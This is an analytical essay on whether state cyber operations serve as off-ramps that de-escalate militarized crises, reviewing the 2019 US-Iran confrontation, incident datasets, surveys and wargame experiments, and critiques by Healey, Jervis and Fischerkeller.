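# Cyber operations as off-ramps in international crises, and the question of AI-driven escalation

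## Why might a cyber operation keep a crisis from becoming a war?

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or degrade a rival's systems. The political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano argue that a government in a militarized crisis (a confrontation with high stakes, a sense of urgency and a raised probability of war) can use a cyber operation where it might otherwise use force. This gives it a way to respond without moving closer to war, which they call an off-ramp. Officials and scholars had long assumed that cyber operations would make international crises more dangerous. Jensen and Valeriano draw on a few historical cases, records of cyber incidents, surveys and wargames. Jensen has since turned to a related question about artificial intelligence, which many analysts expect to make crises escalate faster.

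### The United States and Iran, June 2019

The usual example is the 2019 confrontation between the United States and Iran. The Trump administration had left the international agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program in 2018 and was tightening sanctions. In May and June 2019 it accused Iran of attacking commercial ships in the region, and sent a carrier strike group, bombers and more troops. On June 20 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a US surveillance drone that cost around $220 million. President Trump ordered airstrikes, then called them off. He wrote on Twitter that a general had told him 150 people would die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

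Two days later, newspapers reported that the United States had disrupted Iranian computer systems instead. It is still unclear how many operations there were. One apparently attacked a database that Iran used to track ships, and another reportedly disabled missile sites. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) points out that Trump correctly expected Iran not to respond violently.

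Escalation here means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Airstrikes that killed 150 Iranians would clearly have crossed one. Scholars treat crises as a kind of bargaining, in which each side tries to convince the other of its resolve, for example by moving an aircraft carrier or imposing sanctions, while hoping to avoid a war that would badly hurt both. Doing nothing was therefore also risky, because it could have suggested a lack of resolve. Most states in this position prefer to respond in proportion to what was done to them. In June 2019 a proportionate response was hard to find, and the cyber operations seemed to provide one.

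### From *Cyber Strategy* to the off-ramp

In their 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*, Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness used data on cyber incidents between rival states. They found that rivals tended to respond only to the milder incidents, in kind, and to check an intrusion rather than outdo it. They also described cyber operations as ambiguous signals, covert acts that show resolve without a public commitment. In January 2019 Valeriano and Jensen went further in a paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describing cyberspace as full of covert operations "meant to manage escalation". They were arguing against a more offensive American cyber policy, which they thought would cross thresholds that rivals had so far respected.

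The term "off-ramp" entered the discussion during the Iran crisis. Five days after Iran shot down the drone, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) wrote in a newspaper column, *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, that cyber options give leaders "an off-ramp to war", evidently meaning a way to avoid it. They acknowledged that Iran might see the operations as an attempt to calm the crisis or as an attack that called for a harder response.

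That November they generalized the claim in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?*, an issue brief built mainly on surveys. They argued that cyber operations had so far not given decision-makers reasons to resort to military force, and had tended to offer great powers "escalatory offramps". Besides Iran, they cited a case from November 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian jet. Russia replied with economic threats and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working, but it did not use military force. They also called cyber options "weak instruments of coercion". They saw little prospect that a cyber operation would make a rival back down, but thought it gave a state a way to respond without using military force.

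The fullest statement of this argument is a book chapter, Valeriano and Jensen (2022), in *De-Escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*. They define a cyber off-ramp as a choice either to respond in kind or to de-escalate, using a cyber operation that improves a state's bargaining position without giving up a significant strategic advantage. This definition is broader than the term "off-ramp" suggests, because responding in kind may only keep a crisis at its current level. They apply the term only to reactions, not to first strikes, which they expect to carry real risks.

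Healey and Jervis, who normally count themselves among the pessimists about cyber conflict, use the term "Pressure Release" for the tendency of cyber capabilities to ease tensions between states in times of relative peace. In their account, non-lethal options absorb pressure that might otherwise lead to force, and push the relationship between two states back toward where it was. They doubt that this works in an acute crisis. The term is close in meaning to "off-ramp", but an off-ramp is a choice that a leader makes in one crisis, while pressure release is an effect on the conflict as a whole and is therefore harder to demonstrate.

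### How the mechanism is supposed to work

A cyber operation signals that a government is willing to act, but the government can deny it, and the effects are usually limited and brief. Valeriano and Jensen describe it as a move that takes few resources and gains little, suited to the early part of a crisis. Because neither side has made a public commitment, both can still back away. In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), a collection of short expert answers, cyber conflict scholar Erica Lonergan similarly argues that ambiguity and the lack of physical violence can create "breathing room" in which a crisis winds down.

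The June operations appeared in the newspapers within two days, but they could still count as deniable. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about who attacked from deniability, which is the political room an attacker has left itself to disclaim the act. Deniability can survive even when everybody knows who was responsible. However, in the paper's survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, deniable attacks made the cadets *more* likely to favor an escalatory response, though a milder one than they favored after an attack that nobody could deny. Sukin and Hedgecock attribute this to deniable attacks being low on the escalation ladder, where a further step up has few consequences. If they are right, a deniable operation keeps the level of violence down but does not necessarily end the exchange.

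Americans' support for military retaliation appears to depend partly on the means of attack, even when the death toll is the same. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing about their research for Good Authority, describe a survey of almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon's online labor market. Respondents read about a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure, with varying levels of damage. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, compared with 55 percent for a conventional attack and 62 percent for a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, or may find it less frightening because the culprit is harder to identify and any deaths come days later, without bombs. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding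 to Uncertainty*, think the reason remains unclear, since people respond psychologically to cyber and conventional terrorism in similar ways.

Valeriano and Jensen infer from this survey that a leader who responds with a cyber operation faces less domestic pressure to go further. The survey is limited support for this, because it measured how a public feels when it is the victim of a cyberattack. In June 2019 the victims were Iranian, and a sample of Americans is weak evidence about the pressures on Iran's leaders. The survey also didn't test whether Americans would accept a cyber operation as sufficient revenge for a lost drone. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, provide some indirect support. They found that Americans support retaliation in kind against cyberattacks, so at least the public regards a cyber operation as a real response. Their findings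 also suggest a limit. As The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports them, support for harsher retaliation climbs steadily with the severity of the attack, with no clear threshold. Support for airstrikes, at 42 percent, was also substantial.

In substitution, a leader uses a cyber operation in place of force. Valeriano and Jensen borrow the idea from economics, where two goods are substitutes if a buyer uses one instead of the other, and complements if using one requires the other, as a printer requires toner. A leader in a crisis similarly chooses among diplomatic, informational, military and economic instruments of power. A cyber option adds another choice, and some leaders who would have chosen a show of force will choose the cyber operation instead. A cyber operation also kills nobody directly, so it is less likely to provoke the anger that drives a spiral of revenge.

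Finally, governments keep the response small to protect their intelligence and their tools. A government that has been quietly reading a rival's network will often reveal its presence if it breaks something there, and the rival will then shut it out. The US military calls this trade-off intelligence gain/loss. Once a government has used a piece of malicious code, the target and everybody else can study it and fix the vulnerability it exploits. A tool used against Iran today may be useless against Russia next year. Governments therefore have selfish reasons to save their best tools and respond with older or less valuable ones. This part of the theory is clever because it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. But the same reasons may lead a government that hates to lose its access to reject the cyber option altogether.

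From this reasoning Valeriano and Jensen derive three hypotheses:

1. Cyber operations are not escalation prone. Crises in which states have cyber capabilities should not escalate more than others.
2. States that are considering escalation are more likely to use cyber operations as complements, alongside other instruments of power.
3. States are more likely to use cyber operations as substitutes for other instruments when they see no sign of cyber activity by the rival. Such a rival seems less able to blunt the operation, so it costs less to spend a tool on it.

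### A weak substitute that has to substitute

A cyber operation can serve as an off-ramp only if a leader chooses it instead of, say, an airstrike. Yet Valeriano and Jensen call cyber operations weak substitutes that are "better thought of as complements". The weakness follows from their account of the signal. If a cyber operation has small and brief effects, a state needs many of them, or something else as well, to change a rival's behavior. If states mostly add cyber operations to whatever else they are doing, the operations may be part of the escalation.

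The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis* describes a later confrontation with Iran, in which the Biden administration sent long-range bombers from the United States to strike targets in Iraq and Syria and reportedly conducted cyber operations as well. The article presents the cyber operations as "accommodative signaling", a way to act while avoiding escalation, and notes that they seem to work best alongside other signals. The cyber operations may have helped limit escalation, but they did not replace the air strikes.

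A cyber operation could replace airstrikes and also accompany sanctions, which removes part of the tension. But the hypotheses do not specify in advance which instruments a cyber operation will replace and which it will accompany, so almost any mixture of responses would fit at least one of them. Indeed, Valeriano and Jensen count the 2019 crisis as support for all three.

The other way to reconcile the two claims is to limit substitution to narrow conditions, as Valeriano and Jensen do. This makes the argument consistent but less useful for policy. The United States is most likely to have a serious crisis with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, all of which are active in cyberspace. If cyber operations offer an off-ramp mainly against rivals that show no cyber activity, they may not offer one in the crises where it is most needed.

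### Other explanations of the same restraint

Cyberattacks between states have so far not led to wars. The off-ramp theory is one of several explanations, and they imply different things about the next crisis.

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, argues that most of what states do in cyberspace is closer to spying than to fighting. Rivals race to collect and exploit information, undermine each other's morale and institutions, sabotage each other's capabilities, and place assets in advance to gather intelligence if a conflict comes. States are used to tolerating such activity from each other, sometimes as a safer alternative to war. Rovner allows that cyber operations might give a non-violent option to a leader who feels pressure to act but is wary of force, which is in effect an off-ramp. He doubts that they have much coercive value. On his view, an operation might help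 a leader at home even if the rival learns nothing from it.

Erica Lonergan, who was publishing as Erica Borghard in 2019, and her co-author Shawn Lonergan focus instead on the limits of cyber operations. As Healey and Jervis summarize their argument, these operations are "imperfect tools of escalation" because they may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, their effects are uncertain and often limited, using them reveals vulnerabilities that the target can then fix, and few military responses to them seem appropriate. On this account, restraint has little to do with a desire for peace. The argument also raises a practical difficulty for using cyber operations as an off-ramp, since they may not be ready in time for that either.

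Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett propose that rivals observe tacit limits. Each side has learned roughly how far it can go without provoking an armed response, and designs its operations to stay below that point because neither wants a violent conflict. This explains much about ordinary competition, but it is less clear that it applies in a crisis, where the stakes are higher and the old understandings may lapse. In Gambrill and Schroeder, Fischerkeller accepts that cyber operations do not escalate in day-to-day competition, and says there is no empirical evidence that the same is true in militarized crises.

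All of these explanations predict the restraint seen so far, so the historical record cannot easily distinguish between them. But if Borghard and Lonergan are right, better and faster tools could weaken that restraint, whereas if it depends on tacit limits, a crisis that upsets those limits could end it. Only the off-ramp theory requires that leaders who have a cyber option use less force than they would have used without one.

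### How well does the Iran case fit?

Trump had reasons other than the cyber option to hold back in June 2019. By his own account, he stopped the strike because of the expected deaths. He had also promised to end American wars in the Middle East, and a war with Iran could have hurt his chances of reelection. He might have canceled the strike even without a cyber option. The cyber operations served as an off-ramp only if they made it easier for him to cancel by giving him something else to do. That is plausible, but public accounts do not establish it. Valeriano and Jensen grant that a case study of this kind cannot rule out other causes, and in telling the story they say that the response "possibly" helped to stabilize the conflict. But in their assessment they state outright that the cyber operations "served to de-escalate the conflict", which is more than the case can show.

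Along with the cyber operations, Trump imposed new sanctions on Iran's leadership and threatened further strikes. If Iran was restrained, the threats may have been the reason. An air force would also want missile sites disabled before a bombing raid, and Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that the operations helped prepare for later military action. Iran could reasonably have seen them as the start of an attack.

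The substitution hypothesis, which predicts that states will use cyber operations instead of force when the rival shows no sign of cyber activity, fits the case least well. In their column, Valeriano and Jensen counted 20 cyber conflicts between the United States and Iran from 2000 to 2016, 13 of them launched by Iran, and reported that security firms had seen more Iranian hacking before Iran shot down the drone. In the chapter they nonetheless treat the case as a fit, because Iran did not escalate in cyberspace *after* the American operations and Washington probably believed it had the advantage there. Iran's later behavior cannot have influenced Washington's earlier decision. The belief in an advantage might have, but the hypothesis is about the rival's cyber activity, not about who has the advantage.

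On December 27, 2019, a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, militia supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and on January 3, 2020, an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force. Iran then fired missiles at bases in Iraq and wounded more than a hundred American soldiers. All of this happened within seven months of the canceled airstrike. Valeriano and Jensen treat these events as a separate but linked crisis because six months passed between the two.

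That is defensible as a claim about an off-ramp, since the June crisis did end without a war. It is much harder to defend as a claim that cyber operations released the pressure between the two countries, because most of that pressure was evidently still there in December. Some evidence suggests that they acted as a pressure valve later. Healey and Jervis cite a New York Times report from September 2020 that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States and was allowing only cyber activity. Even so, the more dangerous of the two crises wound down in January when the United States chose not to answer the missile attack, on the grounds that it had killed no one. The absence of deaths had also influenced Trump in June. A response that kills no one may be what gives leaders room to stop, and a cyber operation is only one such response.

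## What do the incident records and experiments show?

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness based *Cyber Strategy* on a catalog of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They took most of the rivals from existing lists of states with a long history of hostility, and added Russia's rivalries with Estonia, Lithuania, Georgia and Ukraine. They define an incident as "a manipulation of code or hardware for malicious purposes" (quoted in Fischerkeller 2021, *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*). A dispute consists of several incidents between the same two states over a limited period. The team worked from public sources, so the catalog omits incidents that both sides kept secret.

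The catalog has since grown. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, use a version that runs to 2016 and contains 272 operations. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as denial-of-service attacks, and 35 were "degradations", which damage or destroy part of the target's networks. Only 11 operations won even a temporary political concession, which fits the view that cyber operations are weak instruments of coercion. A later version, described in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, has 433 incidents up to 2020. Each incident has a severity score from 1, for probing, to 10, for mass deaths, and none scores above 6.

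### How rivals responded

According to the paper's table, 88 of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year. Valeriano and Jensen write that responses tended to be proportional and rarely increased in severity, but in their table 30 of the 88 responses, about a third, were more severe than the original operation. Seventeen of those 30 went up by only one point on the scale. Of the other responses, 39 matched the severity of the original operation and 19 were milder. Escalation within cyberspace was rare mostly because two-thirds of the operations drew no cyber response.

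The table also fits poorly with the book's finding that rivals tend to respond only to the milder incidents. Victims responded to 42 percent of operations of severity 4 or 5 and 38 percent of those of severity 2. The type of operation mattered more, as victims responded to 28 percent of espionage operations but 17 of the 35 degradations (49 percent). A leader looking for an alternative to an airstrike will probably want to damage something rather than spy, so the response rate for the whole catalog is a little too low as an estimate for such an operation.

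These figures cover only cyber responses, so they don't show whether a victim used force instead. *Cyber Strategy* concludes that cyber operations between rivals do not correlate with escalation to a crisis or war. Fischerkeller, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, objects to using this finding as evidence about crises that have already begun.

His objection draws on older research, which found that most military disputes between states never become crises. By one count, only 23 percent of the disputes in the standard dataset included a crisis event, so political scientists built separate datasets for crises. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, a revised version of his essay, Fischerkeller (2022) puts the equivalent figure for the cyber disputes at zero.

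The figure of zero is surprising because Russia fought a war with Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and both countries are on the list of rivals. The figure probably counts only cyber incidents that were themselves crisis events, not all those that happened during a crisis. But Fischerkeller's main point does not depend on the figure being exactly zero. Most of the catalog records everyday spying and harassment at times when neither government expected a war. Later versions cover the years of the Russian-Turkish and Iranian crises, but a handful of crises is too few to establish a statistical pattern.

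### The early games

Real crises with cyber operations are scarce, so Jensen and his colleagues studied fictional ones. In The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, Jensen and David Banks describe games with more than 100 military officers and students. In one, "Island Intercept", players represented China or the United States in a dispute in the South China Sea. Players often tried to de-escalate and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those on the Chinese side preferred to spy, lobby and wait. Jensen and Banks then turned the scenario into an online survey with 800 respondents. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive cyber operations.

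Jensen and Banks concluded that cyber operations may moderate crises, and their results do show restraint. But they also found that players turned to military, economic or diplomatic measures *before* escalating in cyberspace, and suggested that people are uncomfortable there. That order is almost the reverse of what the off-ramp theory predicts. The officials who played the Naval War College's games were similarly reluctant. If leaders share that discomfort, they may not use cyber operations as an off-ramp even when they could.

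### The 2019 survey

For the main survey behind Jensen and Valeriano's Atlantic Council brief, YouGov presented an invented crisis to about a thousand adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel in December 2018 and January 2019. The survey produced 2,993 usable answers. Respondents advised a state called Green in a territorial dispute with another called Purple. The two were rivals with nuclear weapons, evenly matched forces and a history of recent crises. The researchers randomly varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident (the cyber trigger) and whether Green could respond with cyber operations (the cyber response options). Each respondent said whether Green should de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate, and then chose specific measures.

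Few respondents wanted to escalate: 9.9 percent of Americans, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. The brief cites this as evidence that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory. However, respondents' preferences were almost the same whether or not they had cyber options. Across the three countries, 688 of the 1,495 respondents with cyber options chose to de-escalate and 156 chose to escalate. Of the 1,498 without them, 680 chose to de-escalate and 155 chose to escalate.

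The likely reason, as Fischerkeller points out, is that respondents had to state their posture before they saw any of the possible responses, so those with cyber options had nothing yet to react to. On this measure, the survey could not have shown whether cyber options calm people or provoke them.

The specific measures are more informative, because respondents picked them after seeing the list. Among those who wanted a proportional response, respondents with cyber options were less likely to choose a show of military force in all three countries. The share was 27 percent with cyber options and 42 percent without them among Americans, 38 and 51 percent among Russians, and 13 and 19 percent among Israelis. These differences within each country are a better test than the brief's finding that Americans without cyber options chose shows of force "more than expected", because the expected number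 comes from a comparison with Russians and Israelis in the same position.

A longer list of options would have produced much the same result even without substitution. People chose from four proportional measures, or from eight when cyber options were included. Every conventional measure lost support when the list grew. Across the three countries, support for shows of force and for targeted sanctions each fell from 37 to 24 percent. Nothing suggests that cyber options displaced military measures in particular. The most popular cyber option by far was to strengthen Green's own cyber defenses, which is not an operation against a rival.

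Among the few respondents who wanted to escalate, the findings differ by country. Americans chose limited military strikes more often than expected when they lacked cyber options, as the theory predicts. Israelis chose them more often than expected when they had cyber options, which contradicts the theory, but this result comes from only nine people. Among Russians who wanted to escalate and had cyber options, the most common cyber choice was to attack the rival's nuclear command-and-control systems. Only 24 people chose this, but it shows that a cyber option is not necessarily the milder choice.

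### The tabletop experiment

Valeriano and Jensen's 2022 chapter relies mainly on a smaller experiment with more relevant participants. They ran live sessions with 400 people, including 213 students of politics or international relations, 100 members of the military (most often majors) and 40 government officials who worked on foreign policy. About three-quarters were Americans. Small teams received packets that resembled US National Security Council briefing papers, again about a crisis between nuclear-armed Green and Purple.

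Each of the four groups had 100 participants. They first stated their preferred posture and could then recommend three responses from a list of 24. The list had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic measures, which the researchers had rated from de-escalatory to escalatory. Participants with cyber options received another 24 measures, each with the same rating as a conventional counterpart. The researchers added up the ratings of each person's choices to produce an escalation score.

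| Signs of rival cyber activity | Own cyber options | Wanted to de-escalate | Wanted a proportional response | Wanted to escalate | Above-average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 48 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 30 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 41 |

In the most striking result, 57 participants with cyber options wanted to de-escalate when the rival showed no sign of cyber activity, compared with 28 participants without those options. If the experimental conditions had made no difference, the count would have been about 42.5 in each group. Valeriano and Jensen infer that cyber options encourage de-escalation.

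There are good reasons to doubt the small experiment's 29-point gap in posture. The gap disappeared when the rival showed signs of cyber activity. As in the survey, participants stated their posture before they reviewed the possible responses, so it is unclear how the options could have influenced them, unless something else in the packet revealed that Green had cyber capabilities. The survey also made the same comparison, with almost 1,500 people. In its two groups without a cyber trigger, 47 percent of those with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 45 percent of those without them, a gap of only two points. Officers and students may differ from the general public, but the posture result deserves little weight until somebody reproduces it.

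The escalation scores are better evidence, since they reflect choices participants made with the list in front of them. Fifty-nine of the 200 people with cyber options had above-average scores, compared with 89 of the 200 without them. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The longer list does not explain the difference, because each added measure had the same rating as one already there, so a person choosing at random would have scored the same on average with either list.

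The group with cyber options and no cyber trigger already leaned toward de-escalation, so its low scores may reflect that initial preference. The two groups that faced a cyber trigger make a better comparison because they began with almost the same posture, with 41 people in one and 44 in the other wanting to de-escalate. Only 29 of the people with cyber options ended up with above-average scores, against 48 of those without. This is the experiment's best evidence for an off-ramp, even though Valeriano and Jensen expected substitution to be less likely after a cyber trigger.

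### Did cyber operations replace force?

Valeriano and Jensen measure substitution among participants who chose escalatory measures. Of those participants, 11 of 21 used cyber measures when the rival showed no sign of cyber activity, compared with 6 of 35 when it did. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but it depends on the 17 people who used cyber measures. In the most common military substitution, participants chose to compromise individual soldiers' personal data, for example through identity theft or fraud, instead of making a public show of force with ships and aircraft.

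However, the researchers rated those two measures as equally escalatory, so swapping one for the other would not change a person's escalation score. The lower scores must therefore come from people who chose milder measures overall. Some of them may have chosen a mild cyber operation over a harsher conventional response, as the off-ramp theory describes, but the published tables do not show how often that happened.

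The results are less favorable to the idea that states use cyber operations as complements when they escalate. Of the 17 people who escalated with cyber measures, nine drew on three different instruments of power. About 14 would have done so if they had behaved like the others with cyber options, so they combined fewer instruments than the rest. The sample is too small to refute the hypothesis, but the results don't support it.

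Fischerkeller also objects that the researchers decided how escalatory each option was. Their scores understate the benefit of having cyber options if real governments would regard the theft of soldiers' data as much less serious than a naval show of force, and overstate it if governments would regard the theft as more serious because it targets individuals and their families. The experiment does not show which is true, because nobody played the other side and the game ended after participants made one set of choices. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that they tested a single interaction, and that their sample was too small to separate out the effects of nuclear weapons or different types of government.

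Fischerkeller concludes that this research gives no basis for confidence that cyber operations calm a crisis, which goes slightly too far. He describes it as a test of whether people who already wanted to de-escalate preferred options that the researchers had labeled de-escalatory. That is fair for much of the survey, but not for the tabletop experiment, where two groups that started with the same posture made different choices. Having cyber options apparently led people there to choose milder responses. He is right that choosing a milder response is only half of an off-ramp. The crisis also has to look less threatening to the rival, and the cadet experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that it would.

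### The 2024 experiment

In *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (*Journal of Peace Research*), Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) again ran wargames about a militarized dispute between evenly matched rivals, randomizing the cyber trigger and response options. They found that access to cyber options reduced escalatory behavior, and they attribute this to substitution. Participants without cyber options took more conventional and more escalatory actions, whatever had triggered the crisis.

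The finding that cyber options reduce escalation whatever triggered the crisis is an important change from the 2022 chapter, which predicted substitution mainly against rivals that showed no sign of cyber activity. If the finding holds, that restriction may be unnecessary. The finding is consistent with the escalation scores from the tabletop experiment, where cyber options were associated with milder choices under both conditions, but it conflicts with the posture results, where cyber options mattered only when there was no trigger.

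The article also answers part of Fischerkeller's criticism, because its main finding concerns what participants did rather than the posture they declared beforehand. But a finding about people who have cyber options cannot show how a rival would interpret their use. Jensen and colleagues say only that greater availability of such options "might reduce strategic escalation risks". Two of the three authors also ran the earlier experiments, with the same two variables, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

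Other researchers have built games on a similar or larger scale to answer different questions. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players to study how new technologies affect nuclear stability. Another team, writing in *War on the Rocks*, describes Tantalus, a game that combines cyber, nuclear and conventional operations to study how well deterrence works in cyberspace.

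## When could a cyber operation make a crisis worse?

In the off-ramp experiments, no rival responded to a player's choice. Healey and Jervis think a rival's response would depend on how close the two sides were to war, an idea they call "situational cyber stability". They accept that cyber operations have released pressure since the end of the Cold War, when the major powers mostly wanted to avoid fighting each other. In an acute crisis, they expect the same operations to push the two sides closer to war.

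### From pressure release to first strikes

Healey and Jervis describe three ways a cyber operation could make a crisis worse. In the one they call Spark, rivalry in cyberspace itself causes a crisis. Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because, according to US intelligence, he was convinced that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. US Cyber Command later disrupted the main Russian troll farm. This did not lead to war, but each side thought it was responding to the other.

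"Pull Out the Big Guns" begins with a crisis that has little to do with computers. As the stakes rise, governments use the cyber tools they had been saving and worry less about losing access to a rival's networks. In *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After*, Healey (2022) imagined Western leaders who wanted to prevent massacres of civilians but thought a no-fly zone over Ukraine too risky, so they disrupted Russian military networks instead. They might wrongly assume that Russia would not respond with force.

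The Escalation Inversion is a race to strike first. A government that has secretly broken into a rival's systems may lose that access at any moment, so it has a reason to act early if it expects a war. In Healey's example, Russia fears a war on Saturday and launches its cyberattack on Friday, but the United States expects this and starts on Thursday. The race is dangerous even if the attack wouldn't work, because leaders only have to believe that it might.

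Kreps and Schneider found that Americans are less willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack. Healey and Jervis also see a danger in this finding, because a rival may be tempted to try a cyberattack if it thinks the United States won't take one very seriously. This would be a gamble, since many of those surveyed still wanted airstrikes. But leaders in a crisis sometimes gamble, and a widespread belief that cyber operations are safe would encourage them.

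### Has cyber conflict been getting worse?

Only Spark comes with much historical evidence. Healey and Jervis compare four points about a decade apart. In 1988 the US military had no central cyber force, and in one of the most serious recent cases, German hackers had looked for American missile defense research and passed what they found to the KGB. By 1998 the military had a command of about 25 people, including Healey, which helped trace a major espionage campaign to Russia. Its successor had more than 900 staff by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. By then the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, North Korea had attacked Sony, and Russia had twice disrupted Ukraine's power grid in winter.

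The internet also grew enormously over those 30 years, so attacks and staff numbers would probably have grown anyway. Healey and Jervis reply that states took greater risks even with old techniques. For example, the Chinese hackers who broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 only collected information, while in 2016 Russia released the emails it had stolen.

That is a good example, but Healey and Jervis chose the examples, and the staff figures come from one country that started from zero. Valeriano and Jensen's catalog contains no operations near the top of its severity scale. Healey and Jervis also report that no state had yet responded to another state's cyberattack with force, which is a problem for the Spark argument. Either cyberattacks have not yet reached the threshold that would provoke force, or states will tolerate more than Healey and Jervis expect.

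### Does a reversible operation look weak?

US military doctrine suggests that an operation may be less risky if the attacker can stop or undo its effects. A denial-of-service attack, for example, ends when the attacker stops sending traffic. Fischerkeller thinks this is a dangerous assumption in a crisis. He draws on the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A government does this by committing itself so firmly that only the opponent can still back down.

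Fischerkeller argues that a defender that uses a reversible operation shows that it has kept a way out for itself. The opponent may conclude that a little more pressure will make the defender take it. He says successful crisis management should offer the off-ramp to the opponent. He thinks the problem would be especially serious in a crisis over Taiwan, because China would probably see a reversible operation as more evidence of American decline.

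A deniable signal leaves room for backing away, which Valeriano, Jensen and Lonergan value and Fischerkeller worries about. The effect of leaving that room depends largely on what the opponent wants. If the opponent is testing how far it can go, visible hesitation will probably encourage it. If it too fears war, Schelling's tactic of irrevocable commitment could force it to choose between fighting and humiliation. That tactic is also dangerous when both sides use it, because neither can then back down.

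Fischerkeller's argument applies only to operations that a state uses on their own and presents to the opponent as reversible. In June 2019 Trump combined cyber operations with sanctions and threats, so Iran had less reason to think he was uncommitted. A cyber operation may look hesitant compared with an airstrike, but it does not look hesitant if the alternative was to do nothing.

Max Smeets and Herb Lin, whom Fischerkeller cites, suggest that reversibility could encourage an opponent to comply, because it knows that the old situation can be restored if it backs down. That would give the opponent an off-ramp, but the attacker would have to say, at least privately, that it was responsible and what it wanted. This is another difficulty for the off-ramp argument, because a clearer offer makes the attack harder to deny.

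The Tantalus wargame offers some evidence about how strong cyber signals are. Players chose an action, saw any threats from the others, and could then change their minds. Booth and Reddie (2026) report in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that over 394 games with 1,090 players, cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at changing a player's plans. This is consistent with Fischerkeller's view, although almost any threat would look weak compared with a nuclear one.

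### Effects that nobody intended

Even a well-judged signal can cause inadvertent or accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately does something it thinks harmless and the rival reads it as escalation. Fischerkeller expects inadvertent escalation to be more likely with cyber operations because governments have few shared understandings of what is acceptable in a crisis. Accidental escalation occurs when an operation has effects that those who ordered it did not intend.

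He takes three causes of the second danger from Farrell and Glaser (2017), *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*. The target may be so complex that planners cannot predict the effects of disrupting it. The effects may spread to other computers, including civilian ones that share a network with the military. Physical damage may also cascade, for example from a local power grid to the regional grid connected to it.

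Russia's NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, causing havoc that seems to have surprised even the Russians. NATO's cyber defense center said that a state was probably responsible, but called for an international investigation and did not name Russia. In Gambrill and Schroeder, Fischerkeller suggests that NATO members might treat a similar attack as a costly accident in ordinary times, but would be more inclined to invoke Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defense, during a crisis with Russia. Off-ramp operations take place during crises by definition, so a state that uses one can expect less patience with its mistakes.

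The risk depends on the operation. Disrupting one database is much less likely to cause worldwide damage than releasing malware that spreads by itself. Farrell and Glaser also suggest that a cyberattack that leaves something to chance may sometimes be an effective deterrent, but such a threat is hardly an off-ramp, because it works by making disaster more likely.

### Officials who were afraid to use cyberattacks

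Many American officials have apparently shared these worries. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyzes six strategic games held at the Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. The games brought together 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players varied from game to game. In five of the six, players launched offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

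The players were just as restrained when they were attacked. No American team in any of the six games retaliated for a cyberattack, even though the organizers told the teams who had attacked them and some of the attacks were very large. One player explained that cyber was "different psychologically".

Valeriano and Jensen's off-ramp claim requires leaders to see cyber operations as a mild option when they attack and a tolerable one when they are attacked. These games undercut the first condition but support the second. Most of the players would not use a cyber operation before force. Their fear may have made cyber conflict less likely, but it did not give them an alternative to bombing. But they also failed to retaliate, which suggests that a state that does use a cyber operation may get away with it.

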